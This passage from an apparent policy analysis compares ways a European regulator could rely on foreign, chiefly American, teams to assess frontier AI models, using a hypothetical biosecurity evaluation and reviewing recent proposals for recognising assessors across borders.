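A government that worries mainly about a few hostile states can exclude assessors from those states and admit everyone else. The FCC's ownership rule comes close to this. Such a rule keeps most of the expertise. In the invented pool of 20 evaluation teams, excluding only the country with a single team leaves 19, whereas an EU-only rule left 2. The regulator still has to find out who really owns each assessor. The rule also gives it no power to supervise those it admits, so it would need a separate right to inspect them.

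### An American biology team and a European regulator

Suppose the European AI Office wants to know whether a new model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. The developer is in San Francisco and plans to release it in 60 days. The best available team is six biologists in Boston, who would give the model a written test and then spend several weeks trying to get dangerous help from it.

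| Arrangement | What the Boston team must do | Whom the EU can hold responsible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition agreement | Get a designation from a US agency against EU criteria | The US agency and, indirectly, the team | Years of preparation |
| Scheme like Common Criteria | Follow a shared profile under a national certifier | The US certifier | Might cover only the written test |
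| Accreditation network | Get accreditation for each test method | The US accreditation body | Hardly covers open-ended testing |
| Local subsidiary | Open a company in, say, Dublin and staff it | The Dublin company | Experts and records stay in Boston |
| Subcontracting | Sign a contract with a European lead assessor | The lead assessor | The lead may not be able to judge the work |
| Joint team | Work with European biologists | The European members | Disagreements may disappear from the report |
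| Secure on-site review | Travel to San Francisco and work in the developer's room | Depends on the contract | Limits on tools and records |
| Exclusion of named countries | Show who owns and controls it | The team, by contract only | Weak supervision |

Only the last four could realistically be ready within 60 days. The trial periods in the 1998 agreement lasted at least 18 months, so a similar agreement would help with later models but not with this one. It would also need written criteria for a competent biology evaluator, which the EU doesn't yet have. A subsidiary might be registered within 60 days, but hiring and training its staff would take longer.

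The secure room protects the developer's model but could keep European officials out. If the US government again restricted foreign nationals' access, a French official could not enter the room to supervise the six American biologists working there. The EU would then have to trust a report without any of its own people having observed the work.

These arrangements can also be combined. A European lead assessor could hire the Boston team as a subcontractor and add two European virologists to review its work, and all eight could use the developer's secure room. The EU would then have a company under its jurisdiction and two people able to question the Americans' conclusions. The extra costs would be the lead assessor's fee and pay for the virologists' time. The arrangement would still fail if the developer refused access.

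The AI Office can choose among these options because it is hiring experts, as it did for its safety tender. But Article 39 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, allows a body from outside the EU to certify high-risk AI systems as a notified body only if the EU has an agreement with its country.

### Proposals for recognising AI assessors

No government appears to have published a plan for recognising other countries' AI assessors. The closest official project is in cybersecurity, where the EU and the United States promised in their August 2025 trade framework to negotiate a recognition agreement. DIGITALEUROPE's *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026) recommends starting with a few clearly defined product types and using the part of the 1998 agreement that already works for radio equipment. DIGITALEUROPE represents technology companies, which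 would save money by avoiding repeated tests, but its cautious approach fits the history of the 1998 agreement. The first stage would cover connected devices and their security requirements, not what an AI model can do.

Broader proposals on AI governance leave the details open. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) want standards bodies to use certification and assurance to link different countries' rules. Their plan for governments schedules cross-border integration for months 36 to 60, after pilot projects and verification systems. That order is sensible because countries need to know what they are recognising, but frontier models would have gone through many generations by then.

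In November 2026, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* called for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the results are comparable and others can review them. The contributors include Chinese research institutes and companies, the British BSI and SaferAI, so the idea has some support in both China and the West. The report also assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, and found most of them weaker in evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. Many countries would therefore join a recognition scheme as users of other countries' assessments, as Cyprus did with Common Criteria.

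Comparable results would be a necessary first step, but these proposals don't specify who would designate an evaluator, who would inspect it or when a country could refuse its findings. OSHA and the Commission clashed over questions like these, even though they had a signed agreement and were dealing with a familiar product, electrical equipment.
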